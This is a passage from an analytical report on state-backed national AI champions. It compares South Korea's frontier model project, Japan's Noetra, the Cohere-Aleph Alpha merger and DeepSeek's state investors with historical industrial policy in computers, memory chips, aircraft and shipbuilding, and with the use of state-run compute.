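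The new frontier project is separate and much bigger. Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* gives March 2027 as its start. Under the September budget plan reported in 서 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the state will spend 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. The total is 4.65 trillion won, which probably explains why some reports give 4.6 trillion and others 4.7 trillion.

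The chips are the biggest change. Each finalist in the contest expects to have about 1,000 in 2027, while the frontier project will have ten times as many, and newer ones. World AI capacity grows tenfold in a little under two years, so South Korea would have to make another purchase of similar scale to keep its new position.

The data budget should pay for about a trillion tokens, the word fragments on which models train, at roughly $600 per million. The budget is about 13 times what the government spent on shared data for the contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same datasets and suggests upgrading the existing models. The budget plan also includes 25 billion won for a programme to support researchers in generative AI, less than 1% of what the chips cost. If skilled people are the main shortage, this is an odd way to divide the money, though the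 companies may pay their own researchers well.

Ryu has a fairly modest definition of the frontier. In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), he calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He thinks about 5 trillion won from the state, matched by private money, could produce a model close to China's best open models. Choi wants the government to define the goal and say how long it will take to reach, since next year's frontier will be different from today's.

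### One company or several?

The government first considered giving the frontier project to the contest's two winners. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament on 23 October that it had dropped the idea because handing 10,000 chips to particular companies could look like favouritism. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry switched to an open call for bids and replaced grants with shares.

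Bae said that the government had not decided whether to create a special-purpose company, which would be set up solely for this project to hold the chips and employ or borrow the developers' staff. The call is due to accept bids from single firms, consortia and special-purpose companies, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). In a consortium, each company could keep its own researchers and secrets. If a single firm won, the project would concentrate the state's chips without merging any companies. So South Korea has decided to concentrate its money but has not yet decided whether to bring its developers together.

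Motif and other companies outside the contest can bid too. Ryu told 이 that the finalists might get some advantage, but not one that distorts how the state divides its resources. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still didn't know how the government would choose among them or what they could gain. Companies will find it hard to promise billions of won without knowing this.

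The amount of private money affects who controls the new company as well as how many chips it can afford. If private investors match the state won for won, the state could own half of the company. But the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha described a company with 16 trillion won, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. The state would then own 31% if everyone paid the same price per share. Under Korean company law, changing a company's charter takes two-thirds of the votes cast. The state could block a change alone with half the votes, but with 31% it would need another shareholder's support if everyone voted.

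At the price in the budget plan, 11 trillion won would buy about 28,000 more chips, almost three times the state's own purchase. Park worries that the government will press companies to contribute and that this will create a monopoly for a favoured group. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment, which may protect taxpayers. But a bank normally looks for a reasonable return, and that is hard to promise from a model when its best competitors are free to download.

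The decision-making was also informal. Bae said he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the president's office and the finance authorities. In October, a month after the cabinet had approved the money, he said that the project was still at the ideas stage and that some meetings had no finished minutes (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*).

### What South Korea has decided since October

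Parliament approved the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026) reports that the parties cut a new Future Response Fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. The project's money was due to come from this fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). The project seems to have survived the cut. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that the final budget has 4.6 trillion won for developing a top-level model and that the ministry's total for AI is still 9.4 trillion.

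The funding is therefore settled, but the government has not yet chosen a developer. It planned to invite bids in December, as soon as parliament had passed the budget, and to pick the recipients in February at the earliest. If work begins in March, 11 months will have passed since the Mythos preview prompted the rethink, a period in which world AI capacity roughly triples. If a contest had already been running, the government could have given its leading teams extra chips much sooner, though parliament would still have had to approve the money.

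Some Korean academics and business leaders are more worried about who will buy the models. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies and build as few public chatbots of its own as possible. He and Kim Kee-eung of the research university KAIST also warn that concentrating resources could hurt the rest of the industry. Ko wants the government to reserve some chips for smaller firms and universities, and Kim asks it not to neglect young researchers who are working on future methods while others try to catch up.

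The government is already creating some demand. On 15 December it will launch AI services built on domestic models, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). In 2027 it plans to spend 250 billion won on a free chatbot and AI agents for the whole population, run by groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. Officials expect this to pay for renting about 2,000 B200 chips and to serve ten million people a day. If Koreans like the services, domestic developers will get feedback from far more people than the 233 who judged the contest. But because the services are free, the developers would still depend on the state to pay for the next model.

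### Japan's joint venture

Noetra, whose shareholders include several rival developers, is a purer case of concentration than anything South Korea has done so far. The Japanese government may support it with up to 1 trillion yen ($6 billion to $7 billion), nearly twice what the South Korean state plans to invest in its frontier project. Noetra also expects 27,500 Rubin chips, compared with the 10,000 that South Korea's state money will buy.

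It is also slower, since the chips will not be running until June 2028, more than a year after South Korea hopes to begin. Nvidia plans to sell newer generations by then, so Noetra may start its biggest training runs on chips that are no longer the best. Noetra can do research on other machines in the meantime, but it has not yet produced a model by which to judge the venture.

Even if Noetra builds a good model, we may not learn much from it about the frontier gap, because Noetra is aiming at robots and factories. An index of language models would be the wrong test for a system that has to handle physical parts. Robotics has no widely accepted equivalent, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Noetra is six months behind or six months ahead.

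The focus on robots does make the joint venture easier to defend. Text is plentiful on the internet, but records of how machines and workers move are mostly inside companies. No single Japanese manufacturer has enough of them from enough kinds of factory. If Noetra persuades its shareholders to share this data, it will have something that extra chips couldn't provide. That would be an argument for pooling data within one industry, but a much weaker one for merging developers of language models.

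### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha were in very different positions when they merged. Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, trains language models for businesses, and investors valued it at about $7 billion in 2025. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg the same year, was once Germany's main hope for a frontier developer. In 2024 it stopped trying to match the largest general models and concentrated on software that helps companies and public agencies use AI.

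Cohere was worth much more than Aleph Alpha, so its owners should hold most of the combined company after the share exchange. Economically, the deal is closer to a purchase of Aleph Alpha than to a merger of equals. German customers may care about this distinction, since a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers will ask whether decisions are made in Heidelberg or Toronto.

Governments encouraged the companies with funding and purchases but did not take them over. In 2024 Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power. German public agencies were among Aleph Alpha's customers, and the German government had long treated it as an important company. This kind of consolidation costs a state the least because private investors pay for most of it and bear most of the losses.

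But the deal does little to test whether pooling chips closes the gap. Aleph Alpha had already stopped trying to train the largest models, so it could not add a second big training programme. It brought European customers, engineers and relationships with governments, which could increase Cohere's revenue and eventually pay for more chips. Any resulting improvement in benchmark scores would take years to appear, and other causes could produce the same improvement.

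### State investors in DeepSeek

DeepSeek has come much closer to the frontier than any of the others, but Chinese state investment contributed little to that. Founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for the company's early work. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, six months before the funding round in which state investors supplied about 27% of the money.

The shares from that round carry no votes, so they give the state a financial interest in DeepSeek but no formal say over which models it trains or whom it hires. This matters less than it would in France or South Korea, because Beijing has many other ways to influence a Chinese company. Still, the investment has not put DeepSeek under state management.

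State money has not made DeepSeek China's only serious developer, since Moonshot AI also has a claim to be the country's best. China is adding state money to companies that were already competing successfully, whereas Japan chose Noetra before Noetra had built anything.

### The programmes side by side

| Programme | State support | Chips | Best comparable result | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
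| South Korea's contest | About 200 billion won by September 2026 | About 1,000 B200s for each of three teams | 47 against 63 for the leader, by a team since eliminated | Five teams in August 2025, two finalists in February 2027 |
| South Korea's frontier project | About 4.7 trillion won in shares | 10,000 Rubins, plus any bought with private money | None yet | Work due to start in March 2027 |
| Noetra | Up to 1 trillion yen | 27,500 Rubins | None yet | Chips due to run from June 2028 |
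| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Up to C$240 million for Cohere's computing | Mostly rented | None that isolates the effect of the merger | No state timetable |
| DeepSeek | About 27% of the second funding round, without votes | Limited by US export controls | About eight months behind, before that round | State investment grew in October 2026 |

The programmes that concentrate funding the most have not produced results, and the best results so far came before funding was concentrated. South Korea's contest produced a respectable model within a year, with few chips and several developers competing. DeepSeek got within eight months of the frontier while competing with Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Neither case proves that competition caused the progress, but there is no known example yet of a merged national developer narrowing its country's gap.

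A simple comparison between countries would also be biased in both directions. Governments tend to merge developers when they are already worried about falling behind, so consolidated developers may look worse than they should. State investors in China bought much more of DeepSeek after it became famous, which makes state investment look better than it should. With only four countries or deals to compare, no statistical method can correct for these biases.

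The measurements are also too rough to detect a small success, since even China's measured lag has varied by ten months. If a pooled Korean model came out two months closer to the frontier than Motif's, a lucky release date could easily explain the difference. Several models in a row would have to do better to show that pooling helped, and by then the developers would also have bought more chips and changed their methods.

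South Korea could still provide a better test in 2027. The pooled project will have about ten times as many state chips as either finalist of the contest, and Motif may continue without either. If the pooled model is barely better than theirs, chips were probably not the main shortage. If it is far better, the case for large clusters will be much stronger. It would still be unclear whether merging companies helped, because the project adds chips, data and money at the same time as it brings developers together, and a single firm with 10,000 chips might have done just as well.

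## Have national champions caught up before? Computers, chips and aircraft

The AI programmes that began in 2025 are too recent to show whether a merged or state-backed developer can catch the leader. Governments have tried the same approach in other industries since the 1960s, and most of those attempts have already succeeded or failed. British and French computer makers never caught IBM. Japanese memory-chip makers overtook their American rivals, Korean makers then overtook the Japanese, and Airbus overtook Boeing.

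### Computers

In the mid-1960s IBM had about 70% of the world computer market. In 1964 it announced the System/360, a family of mainframes (large computers) that could all run the same programs, so a customer could move to a bigger one without rewriting its software. European manufacturers were far smaller, and their machines were mostly incompatible with one another.

Britain's Labour government responded in 1968 by persuading International Computers and Tabulators to merge with the computer business of English Electric, which had already absorbed Elliott Automation. The state paid £3.5 million for about a tenth of the shares in the new company, ICL, and gave it £13.5 million for research. ICL was the largest computer maker outside the United States, but IBM's revenue was more than twenty times as large.

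ICL inherited two ranges of computers that couldn't run each other's programs. Its customers had built their software around one or the other, so ICL kept selling both while it designed a third range to replace them. The 2900 series arrived in 1974, with another £40 million or so from the state. It became ICL's most successful product, but ICL remained far behind IBM. In 1981 ICL nearly ran out of money, and Margaret Thatcher's government, which generally opposed such rescues, guaranteed £200 million of its loans. ICL cut its staff from 33,000 in 1980 to 20,000 in 1985 and came to depend on Fujitsu for chip technology. Fujitsu bought 80% of the company in 1990 and dropped the name in 2002.

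The merger didn't close the gap, but it is hard to show that it made things worse. General Electric and RCA, two American companies with far more money than ICL, gave up on mainframes in 1970 and 1971. Without the merger, Britain's computer makers might have disappeared a decade or two earlier than they did.

France set out to build a national computer champion after the United States refused, in the mid-1960s, to license exports of powerful computers to the French atomic energy commission, which wanted them for work on the hydrogen bomb. General Electric had also just bought control of Bull, France's main computer maker. President de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul in July 1966, and the government combined several smaller firms into a new company, CII. It gave CII several hundred million francs over the first five years and steered public orders to it. Even so, CII's first large computer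 was an American design built under licence.

In 1973 CII joined Germany's Siemens and the Dutch company Philips in Unidata, a venture to build a common European range of computers. France ended the venture two years later by deciding to merge CII with Bull, which by then belonged largely to the American company Honeywell. It promised the combined firm about 1.2 billion francs in subsidies. Honeywell kept 47% of the shares, even though the French programme was supposed to free the country from American computer companies.

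President Mitterrand's government nationalised Bull in 1982. State ownership kept the company in business and paid for acquisitions in the United States, but Bull lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990. A few years later the state put in another 11.1 billion francs and then sold most of its shares. The state bought Bull again in 2026, this time as a maker of supercomputers.

All three companies were chasing IBM's mainframes. By the time they had respectable ones, the fastest growth was in small computers, and much of it went to new companies. A government that spends ten years catching up with the leader's current product may find that customers have moved on to a different one. The economist Paul Seabright goes further in *National and European Champions*, arguing that if national champions had dominated computing in the 1970s, "we would all still be using mainframes". That is an exaggeration,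 and IBM struggled with the change too.

### Memory chips

In the mid-1970s American companies were usually the first to sell each new generation of memory chip. Japanese officials worried that IBM's next computers would use chips that no Japanese company could make. From 1976 to 1980 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the VLSI project, a joint research project with five rival companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, which means fitting a hundred thousand or more components on one chip. The project cost a little over 70 billion yen. The government lent the companies about 40% of that, to be repaid only if the research made money.

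About a hundred of the companies' researchers worked in a shared laboratory on problems that all five firms had, such as drawing finer circuits with beams of electrons and growing better silicon crystals. But the companies spent most of the money in their own laboratories, and each designed, made and sold its own chips. By the early 1980s they had about 70% of the world market for 64-kilobit memory chips, the newest at the time. Intel, which had pioneered this kind of memory, stopped making it in 1985.

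The VLSI project probably deserves only part of the credit. The companies were large, had profits from telephones, televisions and power equipment, and spent far more on chip factories than the project spent on research. The ministry's next big computing project, the Fifth Generation project, went badly. It started in 1982 and spent ten years and more than 50 billion yen on computers for artificial intelligence. The machines relied on a style of programming based on formal logic that few customers wanted, and ordinary computers soon became just as fast.

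South Korea also had several rival companies when it caught up. Samsung, Hyundai and LG entered memory chips in the 1980s, years behind the Japanese, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest memory maker. The country therefore had little catching up left to do when the government pressed Hyundai and LG to merge their memory businesses. The government wanted to cut debt and duplicate investment after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. In 1999 Hyundai bought LG's business for 2.56 trillion won, although LG had wanted to keep it.

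The merged company, soon renamed Hynix, was heavily in debt when memory prices collapsed. It lost about 5 trillion won in 2001. Its creditors, several of them state-owned banks, lent it more and exchanged much of its debt for shares. In 2002 the board rejected an offer of more than $3 billion for its memory plants from Micron, an American rival. The United States and the European Union treated the rescue as a subsidy and in 2003 put duties of 44% and 35% on its chips. The creditors kept control until 2012, when SK Telecom became the largest shareholder. The company, now called SK Hynix, is a leading supplier of the fast memory that AI chips need, and in 2025 it made an operating profit of 47 trillion won, or $35 billion.

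The merger looked like a disaster in 2002 and a triumph by 2025, but it probably explains little of either result, because Japan tried almost the same thing in the same year. NEC and Hitachi combined their memory businesses in 1999 to form what became Elpida. Elpida took over Mitsubishi's memory business in 2003 and received 30 billion yen from a state-owned bank in 2009. It went bankrupt in February 2012, the same month that SK Telecom completed its purchase of Hynix, and Micron later bought Elpida. A strong yen had made Elpida's chips expensive abroad, while a weak won helped Hynix.

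The two countries had also taken different risks. South Korea would still have had Samsung if Hynix had closed, whereas Japan had no other large maker of the same kind of memory when Elpida failed.

### Airbus

European aircraft makers started far behind. In 1970 Boeing had 60% of the market for large passenger aircraft, Douglas had 26%, and all the European manufacturers together had 13%, according to *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a case study by American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy. In 1967 France, Britain and Germany had agreed to pay the entire cost of developing a European wide-bodied jet, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. The loans to Airbus were unusually generous because it had to repay them only if it made a profit. Its German partner also had guarantees against changes in exchange rates, as the economist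 Gernot Klepper notes.

Airbus needed the generosity because its early sales were slow. It delivered its first A300 in 1974 and only 57 in the first five years. Sales picked up in 1979, after Airbus lent four planes to an American airline, which liked them and ordered more. Works in Progress attributes Airbus's success above all to this attention to customers. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding.

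Catching Boeing doesn't mean that the subsidy was worth the money. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, estimated who gained and lost from the A300, with a simulation of its competition with Boeing's 767. The main feature of their model is a learning curve:

cost of the next plane = h × K^(−0.2)

K is the number of planes the company has already built, and h is a constant. Each time K doubles, the cost of the next plane falls by 13%. To reproduce the actual prices and market shares of 1984, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17% higher than Boeing's at the same K. When they reran the simulation without Airbus, Boeing's 1984 price rose from $50 million a plane to $69 million.

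The table gives the effect of Airbus's entry in their central case, over the life of both planes, with future amounts discounted at 5% a year. The world total is the sum of the other rows.

| Who | Gain or loss, billions of 1974 dollars |
|---|---|
| European consumers | +1.43 |
| European taxpayers | −1.47 |
| American consumers | +2.30 |
| Boeing | −5.28 |
| Consumers elsewhere | +1.81 |
| World total | −1.21 |

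Europe almost broke even, with a loss of $37 million. But the result depends heavily on how sensitive airlines are to price, which Baldwin and Krugman partly had to guess. If airlines are less sensitive than in the central case, the subsidy falls to about $0.3 billion and European consumers gain almost $2 billion. If airlines are more sensitive, the subsidy is about $2 billion and consumers gain only about $1 billion.

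Two economists criticised the model in comments published with it. Richard Harris objected that it included no subsidy for Boeing, although many people outside the United States thought military contracts amounted to one. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have built a competing plane if Airbus had not, in which case Airbus deserves less credit for the lower prices.

The A300 was also only Airbus's first plane. Airbus had several more by 1995, when Neven and Seabright's simulation in *European Industrial Policy* suggested that European governments would make a comfortable return on their investment. In the simulation, the money came mostly from Boeing's profits. Consumers gained only modestly, because each company built fewer planes and so had higher costs, and because competition from Airbus weakened McDonnell Douglas. Seabright concludes that such subsidies may make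 sense for Europe and still leave the world worse off.

A government behind the AI frontier may not mind taking profits from OpenAI, but it should be more worried that its consumers would gain less than Europe's did from Airbus. Without Airbus, airlines would have had to buy this type of plane from Boeing alone. A new AI developer would compete with several American suppliers and free Chinese models, so it can't be expected to lower prices nearly as much.

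### Evidence from Chinese firms

Two statistical studies of Chinese industry cover many more companies than these case histories. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) used a survey of all medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. They excluded foreign-owned and majority state-owned firms, leaving about a million observations, each covering one firm in one year. They examined whether firms became more productive when the government spread its support widely within an industry or when it favoured a few.

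They measured the spread of support as 1 − Σs², where s is each firm's share of the support its industry receives. The measure is 0 if one firm gets everything, 0.9 if ten firms get equal amounts, and close to 1 if very many do. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they excluded each firm's own support when calculating the measure for that firm. They then compared each firm with itself in other years.

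Moving from 0 to 1 on this scale was associated with 3–4% higher productivity for subsidies, 9–10% for tax breaks and 6–8% for cheap loans. The estimate for subsidies rose to about 10% when Aghion and colleagues gave more weight to support for young firms, but it did not rise when they gave more weight to support for large firms.

They explain this with a simple theory. Two companies left to themselves will often make different products to avoid competing. If the government supports both of them in the same industry, they can only get ahead by improving their methods, whereas a tax break for one company has no such effect.

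These results are only weak evidence against backing a single champion. Officials may have spread support most widely in industries that were about to do well anyway. Most of the firms made ordinary goods, and none was a state-owned champion. The effects are also small, and a 10% gain in productivity would do little for a developer with only a few per cent of the leaders' compute.

*Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) studies a case where China did overtake the leaders. In 2006 the government made shipbuilding a strategic industry, and within a few years China was building more ships than Japan or South Korea. Data on the subsidies were not available, so Barwick and colleagues inferred the subsidies from how shipyards' costs changed after the policy began. They used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 and simulated the industry to 2050, with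 and without each kind of support.

China gave its shipbuilders an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) in subsidies between 2006 and 2013. The subsidies raised its share of the world market from 29% to 42%, and 70% of the extra output came at the expense of yards in Japan and South Korea. But for every 100 yuan of subsidy, Chinese shipbuilders gained only 18 yuan in lifetime profit. More than two-thirds of the money went to helping new yards open, many of them small and inefficient. Almost half of China's active yards closed between 2009 and 2020.

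In 2013 the government tried to consolidate the industry with a "White List" of approved yards that would get priority for support. Barwick and colleagues compared 56 yards on the list with the 56 that their model expected to be most profitable. Only 31 yards were in both groups, and the government's list had too many state-owned companies. Subsidising only the most profitable yards would have returned 71 yuan for every 100 yuan of subsidy, compared with 37 for subsidising every yard. The best return in the model, 75 yuan, came from support that was both selective and temporary, ideally lasting three to five years.

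Even that is a loss of 25 yuan to the industry, though China may have gained in other ways. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the additional ships cut freight rates by about 6% and raised China's foreign trade by about 5%, and find some signs that the navy benefited. The same argument applies to AI if a domestic model makes the rest of the economy more productive, but it is weaker because businesses can already use foreign models.

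Aghion and colleagues favour spreading support, while Barwick and colleagues favour selecting firms. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because even the selective policy in shipbuilding left 56 yards competing with one another. Neither study tests what happens when a government backs only one company.

They do differ on new companies. Young firms made good use of subsidies in Chinese manufacturing as a whole, whereas new shipyards mostly wasted them. Shipbuilding used mature technology, and Barwick and colleagues found no sign that yards became cheaper to run as they gained experience. AI methods change much faster, and a small company such as South Korea's Motif can do well, so the case for leaving room for newcomers is stronger in AI than in shipbuilding.

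### The cases people remember

Airbus comes up in almost every argument about national champions because its success made it famous. Concorde is equally famous for losing money. Few people remember the ordinary projects that spent modest amounts of public money and closed.

The champions people remember can give a misleading impression of how often champions succeed. Suppose that 10 out of 100 champions succeed, and that people remember nine of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures. A third of the champions they remember will be successes, although the true rate is a tenth. The bias can also go the other way, because a critic of industrial policy will remember Concorde and Bull. Nobody has a complete list of champions from which to calculate the true rate. In shipbuilding alone, *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024) describes the record of national programmes in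 Europe, Japan, South Korea and China as mixed.

Opinions of industrial policy also depend on when people form them. *The U.S. Response to Foreign Industrial Targeting* (Krugman, 1984) describes the belief that foreign governments' unfair practices had badly hurt American industry as already "virtual orthodoxy" among many business and labour groups. Japan's chipmakers were then close to their peak. By 2012, when Elpida went bankrupt, the same policies looked much less impressive.

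Governments also don't choose industries at random. Britain merged its computer makers because they were weak, so the merged company, ICL, would probably have lost to IBM under any policy. Japan supported chipmakers that already belonged to large and successful companies. Comparing the two without allowing for this makes mergers look worse and shared research look better than they are.

### What the successes had in common, and whether AI has it

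The table lists the successful and failed companies side by side, because the failures may also have had whatever the successes had in common.

| Case | Customers | Large domestic rivals | Time between product generations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Largely British, with favoured access to state orders | None | 5–10 years | Never caught IBM |
| CII and Bull | Largely French at first, with state orders | None after 1976 | 5–10 years | Never caught IBM |
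| Japan's VLSI companies | Computer makers worldwide | Each other | About 3 years | Overtook American rivals |
| Hynix | Computer makers worldwide | Samsung | About 3 years | Nearly failed, then thrived |
| Elpida | Computer makers worldwide | None after 2003 | About 3 years | Bankrupt in 2012 |
| Airbus | Airlines worldwide | None in Europe | About 20 years | Overtook Boeing after 33 years |

Every company that succeeded had to sell to foreigners who could easily have bought from someone else. Elpida did too but still failed, so exporting doesn't guarantee success. But a government can learn early on from export sales whether its champion is any good. ICL and CII got less of this information because their governments were such loyal customers. Barwick and colleagues note that East Asian governments often withdrew support from firms that performed badly, while Latin American governments had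 no good way to do so.

AI is well suited to such a test because anyone can compare a domestic model with its foreign competitors within days of its release. Acting on the result is harder. Seabright finds no evidence that politicians are worse than private companies at picking winners, but thinks they are much worse at closing down failures. He cites a study of British manufacturing from 1980 to 1992, which attributed half the growth in labour productivity to good plants replacing bad ones. A government that has called its only AI developer a matter of national survival will find it hard to stop funding it.

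Many of the successful champions had domestic rivals, but Airbus succeeded without them because it competed with Boeing. A national AI champion would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, unless the government sheltered it from them. Domestic rivals are therefore more valuable as insurance, as Samsung was for South Korea, than as the only source of competition.

Money is a bigger problem. Airbus's backers waited for decades, and Hynix's creditors for about ten years. Waiting paid off partly because their investments kept their value. An aircraft design can sell for twenty years, so Airbus could lose money for the first five and earn it back later. An AI model becomes outdated within months, so a government would have to keep paying for new ones. If world AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a country would need almost 400 times as much compute after five years to keep the same share.

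In other respects, AI resembles aircraft. Seabright thinks the Airbus approach suits few other industries, because aircraft have an unusual combination of high fixed costs, production costs that fall with scale, and fairly similar products. Airlines want to carry a given number of people a given distance safely and cheaply, and designing a plane to do that is largely a matter of spending enough money. Frontier models also have enormous fixed costs, and customers can often switch between them. Compute accounts for most of their performance, so developing them also depends heavily on money. But AI moves faster than the aircraft industry did, so a challenger would have less time to spend that money than Airbus had.

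Japan and South Korea both caught up in memory chips even though a new generation arrived about every three years, so catching up doesn't require a slow-moving industry. But chipmakers knew years ahead what they had to build, because each generation usually held four times as much as the one before. AI developers can predict some of the gains from more compute, but they are less able to predict changes of method, such as the reasoning models of September 2024, which changed what everyone else had to build. A few months' delay also matters much more in AI. Airbus made its first delivery seven years after the governments' agreement, which is about a third of the time that such a plane stays on sale. The time between South Korea rethinking its AI contest and the planned start of its frontier project is longer than the time by which the best Chinese models usually trail the frontier.

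Airbus and SK Hynix also found something to sell that the leader didn't make. The A300 was smaller than the American wide-bodies and cheaper to run than older narrow-bodies, and Boeing didn't offer a close competitor until 1982. SK Hynix sells memory to Nvidia and has never had to beat it at designing AI chips. Noetra's plan to specialise in robots and factories fits this pattern better than South Korea's plan to build another general-purpose model.

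## Is state-run computing used well? China, France, the EU and South Korea

AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a government that leaves them idle gets little for its money. China, South Korea and the EU have paid for large amounts of shared computing, while France has bought a company that builds the computers.

### Sharing out the machines

A government can direct a data centre's work without running it. South Korea owns most of the chips in its programme, but private cloud companies house and operate them. In China, state-owned telecom carriers own about a third of all data-centre capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

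South Korea allocates state-run computing by inviting proposals from researchers and companies and choosing among them. A university with no money can get chips this way, but applicants have reason to ask for more than they need and to keep whatever they get. China mostly sells the capacity. The state television channel CCTV Finance (2026) compares the country's computing network to a power grid, from which customers buy what they need. Customers who pay by the hour have a reason to release idle chips, but a young company may not be able to afford any.

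Scheduling software matches jobs to data centres. Each centre reports which chips are free, and each user states how many chips a job needs, what type, and by when. The scheduler picks a centre, sends the program and data there, and returns the results with a bill. It can also hold a job that isn't urgent until demand falls.

Pooling helps because demand is uneven. Suppose ten centres each run one job at a time and are busy 80% of the time, and that jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length. Standard queueing formulas then give these average waits:

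| Organisation of the ten centres | Average wait, as a multiple of the average job's length |
|---|---|
| Ten separate queues | 4.0 |
| Two pools of five centres | 0.55 |
| One pool of ten centres | 0.20 |

Two pools of computing power may be more realistic than one, because Chinese data centres use different kinds of chips. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software don't run on Huawei's chips, which need Huawei's CANN software. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, it is impossible to combine the two in one seamless cloud, and customers may have to choose their hardware. But two separate pools still give most of the benefit, as long as each job fits inside one centre.

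### Why a network is not a cluster

The largest training runs don't fit inside one ordinary data centre, and spreading them over several is much harder. In the usual method, each site works through different text and calculates a correction for every parameter in the model. The sites then average their corrections before the next step. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, two sites have to send each other about 200 gigabytes at every step.

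If the calculations take ten seconds per step, a link of 400 gigabits per second adds four seconds to carry the corrections, so the two sites together train 1.4 times as fast as one. A link of 100 gigabits per second adds 16 seconds, which makes the two sites slower than one. Developers can hide some of this delay by sending the first corrections while the chips are still calculating the rest. They can also let each site work alone for a hundred steps between exchanges, but the two copies of the model then diverge and may improve less with each step.

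Chinese officials talk more about latency, the time a signal takes to arrive. According to China.com.cn (2026), Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said in June 2026 that latency between the eight national computing hubs was below 20 milliseconds. Low latency is important for financial trading, but it hardly matters to a training run that spends whole seconds moving data.

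Clusters that mix different types of chip waste more time. If half the chips are twice as fast as the rest and every chip gets an equal share of the work, the fast ones wait at every step and the cluster does a third less than it could. Engineers can give the fast chips more work, but then they have to write and test software for both types.

Peng Cheng Lab, a government research institute in Shenzhen, has tried to pool different chips in a network called C2NET. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* reports that the lab's infrastructure helped Huawei develop its PanGu language models, and that the lab also built an open model, PengCheng Mind. PanGu ran on Huawei's chips and PengCheng Mind on Huawei's software framework. These models show that a state laboratory can help train models on Chinese technology, but they are little evidence that distant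 data centres with different chips can train a single model together.

The same distinction applies to China's newer supercomputing internet, which connects more than 30 centres with 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the usual type of AI chip. The network is much less useful for a frontier training run than 200,000 chips at one site would be. Its main site in Zhengzhou, which opened in April 2026, is better suited to such a run because it has more than 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips. CCTV Finance emphasises the network's scientific work.

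### What counts as use

A data centre can look busy or empty depending on the measure. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, recommends three rates: the share of planned equipment that the operator has installed, the share of installed chips that it has allocated to customers, and the share of chips that are steadily doing productive work.

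Suppose a centre has installed 80% of its planned chips and allocated 75% of those to customers, who keep half of them working. Only 30% of the planned capacity is in use, but the operator could honestly report a rate of 80%, 75% or 50%.

Even the third rate doesn't show whether the work was worth doing. A failed training run keeps chips as busy as a successful one. A shared centre also shouldn't aim for 100%, because queues become very long as use nears that level. In the earlier example, if a centre with its own queue is busy 95% of the time, the average job waits 19 times as long as it takes to run.

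### China's under-used data centres

China launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme in 2022, when 80% of the country's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west. The government wanted companies to build data centres near the cheap power and serve eastern customers from there. Local governments responded eagerly, and by late 2024 nearly 150 AI computing centres were operating and almost 400 more were under construction or planned, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

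Many of the centres had few customers. In July, four people told Reuters (2025) that use was around 20–30%. A project manager said investors and local governments had expected state bodies to buy the computing and had built without checking demand. More than 100 projects had been cancelled over the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Irene and Nick describe a western centre, more than 20 kilometres outside its city, that had filled less than half of its racks and was using less than 30% of the servers in them. It was therefore using less than 15% of its planned capacity, and it cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run.

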